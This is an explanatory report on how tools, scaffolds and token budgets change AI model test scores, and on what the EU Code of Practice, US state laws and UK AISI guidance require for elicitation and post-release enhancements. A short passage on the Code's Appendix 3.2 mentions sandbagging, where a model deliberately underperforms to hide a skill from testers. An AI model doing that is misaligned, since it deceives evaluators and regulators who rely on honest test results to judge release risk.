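# What regulators expect when AI models are tested with tools and later enhancements

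## Why does it matter which tools a model is tested with?

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Developers and some government bodies run these tests before a model's release, partly to learn whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Several laws and official guidance documents now rely on the results. The tools the model has during the test, the software that runs it and the amount of computing it may use can all raise or lower its score. After release, other people can add tools and software that the testers never tried.

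### The basic terms

Suppose someone pastes three years of household electricity bills from a spreadsheet into a chat window and asks in which month they paid the most per unit. The model, meaning the trained network itself, replies at once, and with that many figures it may well make a mistake. If the same model has a command line, the text window through which programmers operate a computer, it can write and run a short program to do the division. The program crashes because half the dates are in American order. The model receives the error message, corrects the program and finds the right month on the second or third attempt.

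Nobody retrained the model between the two answers. It gained *tool access*, the ability to act through other software, and a *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that passed its commands to the computer, kept a record of earlier steps and fed back the error message. The longer route also used more *inference compute*, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A company that bundles the model, the scaffold and the command line into a bill-checking assistant has built an *AI system*.

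*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test, for example with prompts, scaffolds, tools or further training. A tester who tried only the pasted spreadsheet would report that the model is unreliable with bills, and would underestimate what it could do for a customer with a command line. This mistake is called *under-elicitation*. It hardly matters for electricity bills, but in a test of whether a model can break into a company's network, it can make the model appear to fall below a safety threshold that it actually exceeds.

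### What people can add, and who can add it

A *post-release enhancement* is any change after release that raises what a model can do. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted the techniques of the time into five types. (Their own term, "post-training enhancements", is a little wider, since a developer can apply most of them before release as well.) Their list still serves, with inference compute added as a sixth type:

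- Tools, such as a web browser, a calculator or a database. The developer can build them in, a company building on the model can connect its own, and a user with modest technical skill can often do the same.
- Prompting, for instance showing the model a few solved examples first. Anyone who can type can do this.
- Scaffolding. Anyone who can program can write a scaffold, and many more people can download one. AutoGPT, a scaffold around OpenAI's GPT-4, was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023.
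- Solution choice, which means generating many candidate answers and picking one by vote or with a checking program. Companies and users can both do it, though training a specialised checker takes more expertise.
- Data, meaning better material for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. This requires either the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) or a fine-tuning service from the developer. For a closed model, then, the developer decides who can do it. For a model with downloadable weights, nobody does.
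- More inference compute: longer runs or more attempts. Whoever pays the bill can add this.

Enhancements are awkward for a regulator because they cost so little compared with training a model. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of fine-tuning at typically under 1% of the cost of the original training, and sometimes under 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4. Many organisations can therefore afford to enhance an existing model, though few can pay to train a new one that advances the frontier.

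### How large the gains are

Davidson and colleagues compared enhancements in terms of training compute, because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test doesn't mean the same thing as a ten-point gain on a reading test. They start with the score that a model trained with compute C reaches with the enhancement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would have needed to reach the same score. The ratio C′/C is the *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

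Davidson and colleagues calculate the gain from tools using Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² computing operations. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it outscored GPT-3, a much larger model without tools, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a gain of roughly 20, which they treat as a lower bound because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than matching it. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. In translation, however, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it had a translation tool, so its gain there was 1, meaning no gain. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

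These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took the scores from other papers, often comparing models from different families. The inventors of a technique may also have chosen benchmarks on which it does well. One estimate, for a mathematics model that took a majority vote over many answers, came to 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their figures look implausibly high. The measure also fails where a bare model cannot do a task at all, because no amount of extra training gives a sensible C′. One example they mention is an agent that planned chemical syntheses and ran them on laboratory robots, which is arguably the kind of case a safety regulator cares about most.

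The models in that review are now several generations old. Measurements from 2026 give the raw change in scores, and the clearest are for hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the time horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and at roughly 14 hours with 50 million. One of UK AISI's practice networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

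Budgets of that size are affordable. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports joint tests with the security company Irregular in which a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive for evaluators because they run many tasks many times, which an attacker with one target doesn't need to do.

Outside hacking, the gains from larger token budgets vary more between benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models through five benchmarks with the same scaffold, and compared scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at a larger one. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, but this figure is rough because it comes from only twelve problems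 and has a spread of ±11.0. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Scores on two software engineering benchmarks and a medical one changed by 1.3 points or less.

UK AISI's July summary gives a gain of about 25% for the same two software benchmarks. This differs from McFadyen and colleagues' result because the two measure from different starting points. The 25% is the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues start at the top of the range that published tests use, about 7 million tokens for one benchmark and 16 million for the other, and most of the improvement happens before then. A tester who capped the run at 1 million tokens would have missed that improvement.

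Repeated attempts raised scores on every benchmark, by between 6.4 and 17.3 points. These gains need some discounting because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any one of a model's answers was right, and in half of the runs the model received feedback after each submission on whether it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. In practice, someone attacking a server finds out immediately whether the attack worked, while someone asking a medical question usually has no such check. The gains from extra attempts are therefore probably most realistic in cybersecurity, where they are also among the most worrying.

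The effect of the scaffold is harder to isolate. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on everyday assistant tasks that require web searches and file reading. Each model worked in three scaffolds: a plain loop of reasoning and acting, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 if they are counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The plain loop also had a slightly different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, so the tools may account for some of the difference.

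Some apparent scaffold effects are caused by time limits. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a 20-point gap between scaffolds running GPT 5.4 on a set of command-line tasks. The gap closed when they extended the time limit. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5. The slower scaffold had been running out of time on tasks that the model could do. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 coding tasks, each in three scaffolds, and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

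Evidence is mixed on whether better models gain less from scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding tasks, depending on the scaffold, and only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Starace predicted the same narrowing before running the experiment, but it did not appear. On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from an elaborate scaffold. With results this uneven, a regulator could not write a standard correction, such as "add 20 points for tools", into a rule. The gain depends on the task, the model and the budget, so it has to be measured.

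### Three questions for anyone writing a rule

Testers could test the bare model, the product as the developer plans to sell it, or the model with the best tools an outsider could attach. Testing the planned product makes sense when the developer controls every way of reaching the model, but it is a poor choice when the developer also sells direct access to programmers or publishes the weights, because outsiders will then attach their own tools.

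Two teams can use the same command line and scaffold and report very different results if one runs each task once on a small budget while the other spends weeks on prompts and lets the model run until its score stops rising. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the developer had set its danger threshold at 20%, the first team would clear the model and the second would not.

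More effort is not better for every purpose, though. On one set of narrow tasks, UK AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. A test built for comparing models year by year can therefore be the wrong one for deciding whether a model is safe to release. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that attackers differ widely in skill and computing power, so it also matters whose effort the testers are imitating.

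Even a thorough test reflects only the tools and prices of the day. Somebody may publish a better scaffold a month later, and as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford a run that once required a well-funded group. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures would start at a capability level somewhat below the one that looks dangerous. They did not show how wide the buffer should be, and the 2026 measurements do not settle it either, since the gains range from almost nothing to a sevenfold longer time horizon. The other option is to test again when something changes, but then the rule has to define which changes count.

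### The texts and their legal force

Most of the official texts cover one of these questions more fully than the others, and they also differ in legal force. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. The chapter concerns only the few providers whose models fall under the Act's rules on *systemic risk*, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the whole Code, while xAI has signed only this chapter.

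The two American state laws are binding, while guidance from the United States federal government and the safety institutes is advisory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both apply to *frontier developers*, those who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both laws add duties for frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

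| Text | Date | Legal force | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act, which is binding | Providers that sign it and have models with systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | Approved 29 September 2025; applies from 1 January 2026 | Binding, with civil penalties | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
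| New York, RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Binding; for large developers, penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| United States federal guidance | Several documents | Advice | Nobody |
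| UK AISI publications on testing | Several documents | Advice | Nobody |

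## What does the EU Code require before a model is released?

Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which is binding law, requires a company that wants to offer one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate the model and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The article does not specify which tools the model should have in a test or how hard the testers should try. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code covers both points, but only for providers that have chosen to sign it.

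### Legal status

Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised but not guaranteed way to show that it complies with Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the final text of the chapter, states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could therefore in principle find that a Signatory had followed every measure and still failed to comply with the Act. Such a finding would be awkward, because the European Commission and the AI Board have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

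A provider that doesn't sign the Code may use other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code also informs how the Commission judges those methods.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Cohere, IBM and the developers named earlier. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the 21 have probably never made a model that the safety chapter covers. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the two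 American state laws. The chairs worried that the Act's threshold would soon cover too many models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to run its own evaluations, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fines are for breaches of the Act. The Code has no penalties of its own, but a Signatory that ignores the chapter's rules on testing loses its easiest defence against a claim that it breached the Act.

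The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission soon used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The only figure for the number of recipients, more than thirty, comes from a Spanish technology blog, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026).

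*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman reminded providers that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. It also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups urging the EU to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter suggests that the Commission had not yet taken any of those steps.

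The European Commission has begun to publish material on how to apply the chapter. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company manages risk, and the AI Office has held a workshop on who qualifies as an external evaluator. Neither is about elicitation, so Signatories have to work mainly from the chapter's wording on that subject.

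### Which risks and which versions

Before releasing a model, a Signatory carries out a full systemic risk assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses them (partly by testing the model) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The testing rules in Appendix 3 apply to this assessment, but not to the lighter checks that a Signatory runs at other times, such as when training reaches a set amount of computing.

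As a first step, before any testing, a Signatory has to consider where a risk might come from. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources, including the model's ability to use tools and its access to tools, computing power or physical systems such as critical infrastructure. The ability to use tools includes "computer use", which covers operating software and hardware outside the model. The appendix counts access among the model's *affordances*, the things that its configuration and setting allow it to do. A model can have the ability without the access. For example, a model sold only in a chat window may already be able to work at a command line, and it can do more damage once a customer connects one.

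The glossary treats "versions with access to different tools" as versions of one model, so a provider that tests the plain chat version and finds it harmless can't treat the version with a browser and a command line as a separate product that needs no test. "Model" generally means all the versions that together give rise to the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. This doesn't oblige a Signatory to run every test on every version, because the versions a particular rule refers to can depend on context.

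Recital (b) also covers software that the provider may not have made. Although the chapter applies to providers of models and not to providers of AI systems, under the recital a risk assessment should include, as far as "reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software into which someone may build the model, and the computing power available when it runs. In EU texts, a recital guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. Recital (b) is still relevant to Appendix 3.2, because "reasonably foreseeable" covers more than the appendix's own wording.

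### Appendix 3.2 on elicitation

Appendix 3.2 requires Signatories to evaluate their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice, so a Signatory can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are no stronger.

The Code's glossary also defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model systematically so that testers can accurately measure the full range of abilities, tendencies and effects that "can likely be attained". This range goes beyond the model's everyday performance but does not include everything imaginable. The entry does not specify who would attain these results, or how long after release.

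Signatories must use techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test, for example *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability. Better tools help with under-elicitation but may do little to prevent deception, since a model that is hiding a skill can keep hiding it when it has a browser.

The sentence ends with examples of what testers can do: fine-tune the model, work on its prompts, and adapt test-time compute (also called inference compute), rate limits (caps on how many requests a user may send in a given time), scaffolding and tools. These examples cover five of the six types of post-release enhancement described earlier. The sixth, solution choice, is not named, although a larger compute budget and looser rate limits make it possible.

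Samwald and colleagues introduce the examples with "such as". The glossary specifies that whatever follows "including" is a minimum, but it has no such entry for "such as", so the listed techniques are legally only illustrations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares company practice with the Code, also treats them as examples. A Signatory does not breach the appendix merely by never fine-tuning its model for a test. It would have to show that its elicitation was state of the art without fine-tuning, which may be easy for one risk and hard for another.

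The appendix also doesn't specify a token budget, a number of attempts or a list of tools. Budgets of 2 million and 50 million tokens could both count as "adapting" test-time compute, although in UK AISI's example the choice between them decided whether the model passed. To rule out the smaller budget, the AI Office would have to argue that it was below the state of the art or that it failed one of the two minimums in the appendix's second sentence.

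### Matching the attacker

The first minimum is that testers match the elicitation ability of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". A scenario describes how a risk could turn into harm, and Signatories write their own. If a hacking scenario involves a student with an ordinary subscription and a downloaded scaffold, a fairly modest test is enough. Matching a criminal group that employs programmers and can pay for hundreds of long runs would take custom tools, a large token budget and weeks of work on the scaffold.

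Because Signatories write the scenarios, they largely choose which attacker they must imitate. The chapter requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". Appendix 1.4 limits this freedom somewhat by listing four risks that every Signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Its description of cyber offence includes both making attacks easier for novices and increasing the impact of attacks, so a Signatory whose scenarios involved only novices such as students would leave out half of it.

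The chapter's rules on protecting models from theft define "non-state external threats" as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Appendix 3.2 doesn't refer to this definition, and the text doesn't require Signatories to use it in their hacking tests. They could still do so, and it would be a reasonable choice for an evaluator who wants a concrete budget.

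Some risks involve no attacker. For example, if people lose control of a model doing ordinary office work, there may be no misuse actor to match. The first minimum then adds nothing, but the general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation still applies. It also applies when the scenario's attacker is unskilled, because the appendix introduces both minimums with "at least".

### Matching the expected use

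The second minimum requirement is that testers match the model's "expected use context". The appendix gives "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" as its example. A provider that plans to sell a coding agent with a command line must therefore test the model in a comparable setup, though not necessarily in the finished product. A Signatory can tell what use to expect from two groups of integrations.

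The first group consists of integrations "planned or considered for the model". The word "considered" makes this broader than a list of approved products. If a product team has discussed connecting the model to customers' email accounts but has not decided, that connection already counts. The appendix does not specify how serious the discussion must be, but it would be odd if every passing idea required a test.

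The second group consists of integrations "currently used for similar models", if the Signatory knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. The glossary defines a similar model by its capabilities, propensities and affordances, so a competitor's model can qualify. Suppose a security firm has built a rival's model into an agent that searches company networks for weaknesses. A Signatory that has read about the agent and sells a comparable model to programmers would have to test its model with equivalent tools, even if it has no plans for such a product.

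Both conditions leave loopholes. Appendix 3.2 does not require Signatories to look for integrations, so a Signatory that pays little attention to the market has less to match. Another measure partly makes up for this by requiring Signatories to gather general information relevant to each risk and use it when designing their tests, with market analysis as one suggested method. The text also does not settle whether a provider can exclude a use by banning it in the terms of service or must make it technically impossible. A ban that the provider can't enforce looks like a weak basis for excluding a use.

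An integration that nobody has planned and nobody has yet built for a similar model falls outside both groups. It may still be reasonably foreseeable, so an evaluator could argue from recital (b) that a state-of-the-art test should cover it. The chapter's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its purpose supports this argument. But the argument rests on the general standard in the appendix's first sentence, which is much harder to apply than a list of products.

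Under the two minimums, Signatories cannot test only the bare model if people will use it with tools. If the planned product differs from the attacker's likely setup, they must test both.

### Rigour, time and staff

Giving a model every relevant tool doesn't guarantee an accurate result, so Appendix 3.1 also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. The glossary suggests ways to show this, such as repeating the test under different conditions and reading the model's step-by-step records. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model will behave outside the test. One way to show this is to document how the test environment differs from the real one. Missing tools would be one such difference. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results, which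 Signatories can support by giving the AI Office their code, test environment and elicitation techniques.

Appendix 3.3 applies the same standards to safeguards. If a Signatory's case for release depends on the model refusing dangerous requests, the Signatory must test how well those refusals hold up against prompts designed to bypass them and fine-tuning intended to remove them.

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A member might show this expertise through a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Teams must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters for elicitation because a model that refuses a task scores zero even if it can do the task.

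Teams must also have enough computing power for "sufficiently long" runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower scores. An engineer who reads the records of failed runs can find faults such as the time limit that distorted Buchanan and colleagues' comparison of scaffolds.

The rules give at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as an example of the time that "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Four weeks is reasonable for a team with a working scaffold and a tested set of tasks, but a team that has to build both might spend most of that time before its first useful run. The appendix allows for this by making the time depend on how new the method is.

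### External evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, both the Signatory and independent external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators must also follow Appendix 3, including its rules on elicitation, and must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory. The Signatory must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, as it does for its own staff.

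The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed assessment or was on the market before the chapter was published. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in features such as affordances that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk. A provider that connects an old model to powerful new tools may therefore be unable to use this exception, even if the network is unchanged.

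The second exception is for Signatories that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. They can go ahead without one, but they must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The AI Office has started to elaborate on only one part of the testing rules, which is who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 at which the AI Office proposed to experts from 19 organisations a system for scoring evaluators on skill and independence. The AI Office published its report in October as its current view, open to change. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a second workshop for January 2027, which will discuss evaluators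 who work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could see which tools the company's own teams attach to a model, which an outsider with a few weeks of remote access might never learn.

### What the Model Report must contain

The AI Office learns about all this mainly through the Model Report, the document in which a Signatory explains how it assessed a model and why it finds the risks acceptable. The Signatory normally has to submit the report by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.3, it must include:

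- every test result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with a description of how the testers ran and scored the test and "how the model was elicited";
- a comparison of scores across versions of the model and across test settings, and with human scores where these exist;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks with the model fully elicited;
- the Signatory's assumptions, and its doubts, about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems;
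- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had.

The AI Office may learn more about elicitation from the random samples than from the description. For example, a report can truthfully state that the model had a browser, while the samples show that the browser failed to load a page in three of five runs. If five samples are too few to judge, the AI Office can ask for more.

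Measure 7.3 provides no template, so a description of how testers elicited a model's capabilities could be one sentence or twenty pages long. GovAI sees the effects in biology, where providers' evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that evaluations have concentrated on the standard public release. They have less consistently covered other settings, such as trusted access programmes that give selected users special access, even though these settings may change the biological risk. The glossary's broad definition of a model gives the AI Office grounds to ask about versions with fewer safeguards.

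The broader criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) is that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is slightly overstated for Signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method, and to supply both if the AI Office asks. The criticism is stronger for public disclosure. Signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so an outside researcher may never find out how many tokens or which tools a test allowed.

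### What changed after the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) was open for comments until 30 March 2025, a little over three months before the final Code was published. Its safety section covered elicitation, AI systems and the context of use in three separate measures. The safety chapter of the final Code combines the main points in Appendix 3.2.

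| Point | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | State-of-the-art elicitation, "appropriate and proportionate to the systemic risk assessed" | "At least" state-of-the-art elicitation; proportionality is a general principle in recital (c) |
| What testers look for | The upper limit of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities, propensities and effects | Capabilities, propensities, affordances and/or effects, with no mention of an upper limit |
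| Attackers | Match their "realistic" ability, with a note that some could not fully elicit the model | Match their ability as a minimum, without the note |
| Products | Take reasonably foreseeable integrations into account, as necessary | Match planned or considered integrations, and known ones of similar models, as a minimum |
| Integrations the provider can't see | Best efforts to get information from licensees and companies that build on the model | No such duty in Appendix 3; recital (e) stresses cooperation |
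| Time | 20 business days "could" indicate enough time; the amount also depends on how stable the model is | 20 business days "is appropriate" for most cases; no mention of stability |

The change on attackers makes the final text stricter. The draft required testers both to find the upper limit of the model's abilities and to match the realistic skills of attackers, some of whom would never reach that limit. A Signatory could have cited an unskilled attacker to justify a weaker test. The final text makes the attacker's ability the minimum for testing, so that argument is much harder to make.

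For products, the final text makes matching the expected tools a minimum instead of something to do "as necessary". But it is also narrower, because the operative text no longer includes the words "reasonably foreseeable", which remain in recital (b), or the duty to ask licensees what they are building. The final text also drops the instruction to elicit capabilities that are only foreseeable. Signatories deal with later improvements mainly through the safety margin, an allowance they add when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

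The final Code also cut parts of the draft that covered testing conditions. The draft's list of what evaluators might need included letting the model run scripts or operate a browser. Appendix 3.4 has no equivalent, so a team that wants those tools has to rely on Appendix 3.2. The draft also treated a model as stable only once core functions such as tool calling had stopped changing. Without that criterion, a Signatory has more room to evaluate an early version whose tool use is still improving, although it must still make sure that the results apply to the version it sells. The final Code also dropped the draft's quality standard for results sent to the AI Office, which was that of a paper accepted at a major machine learning conference or a leading journal.

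The second draft tried to measure elicitation effort directly, with performance indicators based on "engineering hours spent". The drafters dropped these indicators from the third draft because hours seemed a poor fit for the size and structure of many providers, and counting them would not have been sufficient anyway. They did not replace the indicators with another measure of effort.

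## What does the EU Code require when a model gains abilities after release?

Before releasing a model, a Signatory to the Code has to leave a margin for later improvements when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. After release, it has to watch for changes and reassess the model when a change is big enough to matter.

### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires each Signatory to define *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the Signatory must explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also include a safety margin. For example, if a Signatory won't release any model that succeeds in more than 20% of simulated attacks, and its latest model succeeds in 12%, its margin is eight percentage points.

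According to Samwald and colleagues, the margin has to allow for capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation during it, and safeguards that people bypass or disable. In the example, the same eight points would have to cover a better scaffold published next year, a token budget that was too small, and a new way to get around the model's refusals. A larger token budget alone could use up a margin of that size, as it would in UK AISI's example.

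The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the measure does not specify a minimum size, a unit or the period the margin must cover. The Model Report must include details of the margin, so the AI Office can at least compare Signatories' choices.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its framework under the Code, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It adds "appropriate safety margins" but publishes no figure for them. Its one example is that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. That example concerns uncertainty about a model's current abilities and doesn't show how much margin OpenAI leaves for future scaffolds, although the full framework, which the AI Office receives,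 may do so.

Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory must also act before release if it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will "soon" stop being acceptable. If a company plans to connect a browser to the model next month and expects this to make the risks unacceptable, it can't rely on today's finding that they are acceptable. The Code doesn't define "soon".

### Other duties to look ahead

Measure 7.2 requires the Signatory to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold. A useful condition would be checkable, such as a public scaffold that raises the model's success rate above 15%. But a Signatory could also write "significant progress in agent software", because the Code requires tiers to be measurable but doesn't require the same of conditions. Signatories have some incentive to be vague, since a listed condition that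 comes true is a reason to update the Model Report. OpenAI says it documents such conditions, but its public summary doesn't list them.

Measure 7.3 also requires the Model Report to describe, at a high level, the techniques and assets that the Signatory intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and to explain how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. This part of the measure doesn't mention affordances, although Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe them for the current model. The description clearly has to include plans for further training, but it may not have to include a plan to give the existing model access to customers' databases, and it certainly doesn't have to include the plans of other companies and users.

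The longest period is in Measure 1.3, which covers the Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how a company manages systemic risk across all its models. A Signatory has to assess its Framework at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the Framework has become inadequate, for example because a model's capabilities have materially changed. The assessment must consider how the company expects its models to be developed, sold and used over the following 12 months. The glossary defines "use" as use by the Signatory or by other actors, so this forecast also covers use with outsiders' tools. The assessment checks whether the company's processes are adequate, but it doesn't require a new test of any model.

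| Provision | What the Signatory has to look ahead to | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 4.1 | Later capability improvements, errors in the assessment, weaker safeguards | None given |
| Measure 4.2 | Risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable | "Soon" |
| Measure 7.2 | Conditions under which the justification would fail | None given |
| Measure 7.3 | Its own development plans and the versions that may result | Six months |
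| Measure 1.3 | How people will develop, sell and use its models | 12 months |

None of these provisions specifies which future enhancements a test has to cover. An evaluator testing a model in December can't tell from them whether to allow for scaffolds developed by the following March or over the next two years.

The margin arguably only needs to cover the six months until the next Model Report, since signatories normally have to renew the report that often for their most capable models. This argument is fairly convincing for a model that runs on the company's own servers, where the company can add safeguards or withdraw access if the next assessment goes badly. It doesn't work for a model with downloadable weights, because people can keep their copies and go on improving them for years.

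### Trigger points

Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at *trigger points* throughout a model's life. These are events or amounts that each Signatory chooses in advance and justifies in its Framework. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. If the test results are concerning, the Signatory extends the assessment or carries out a full one.

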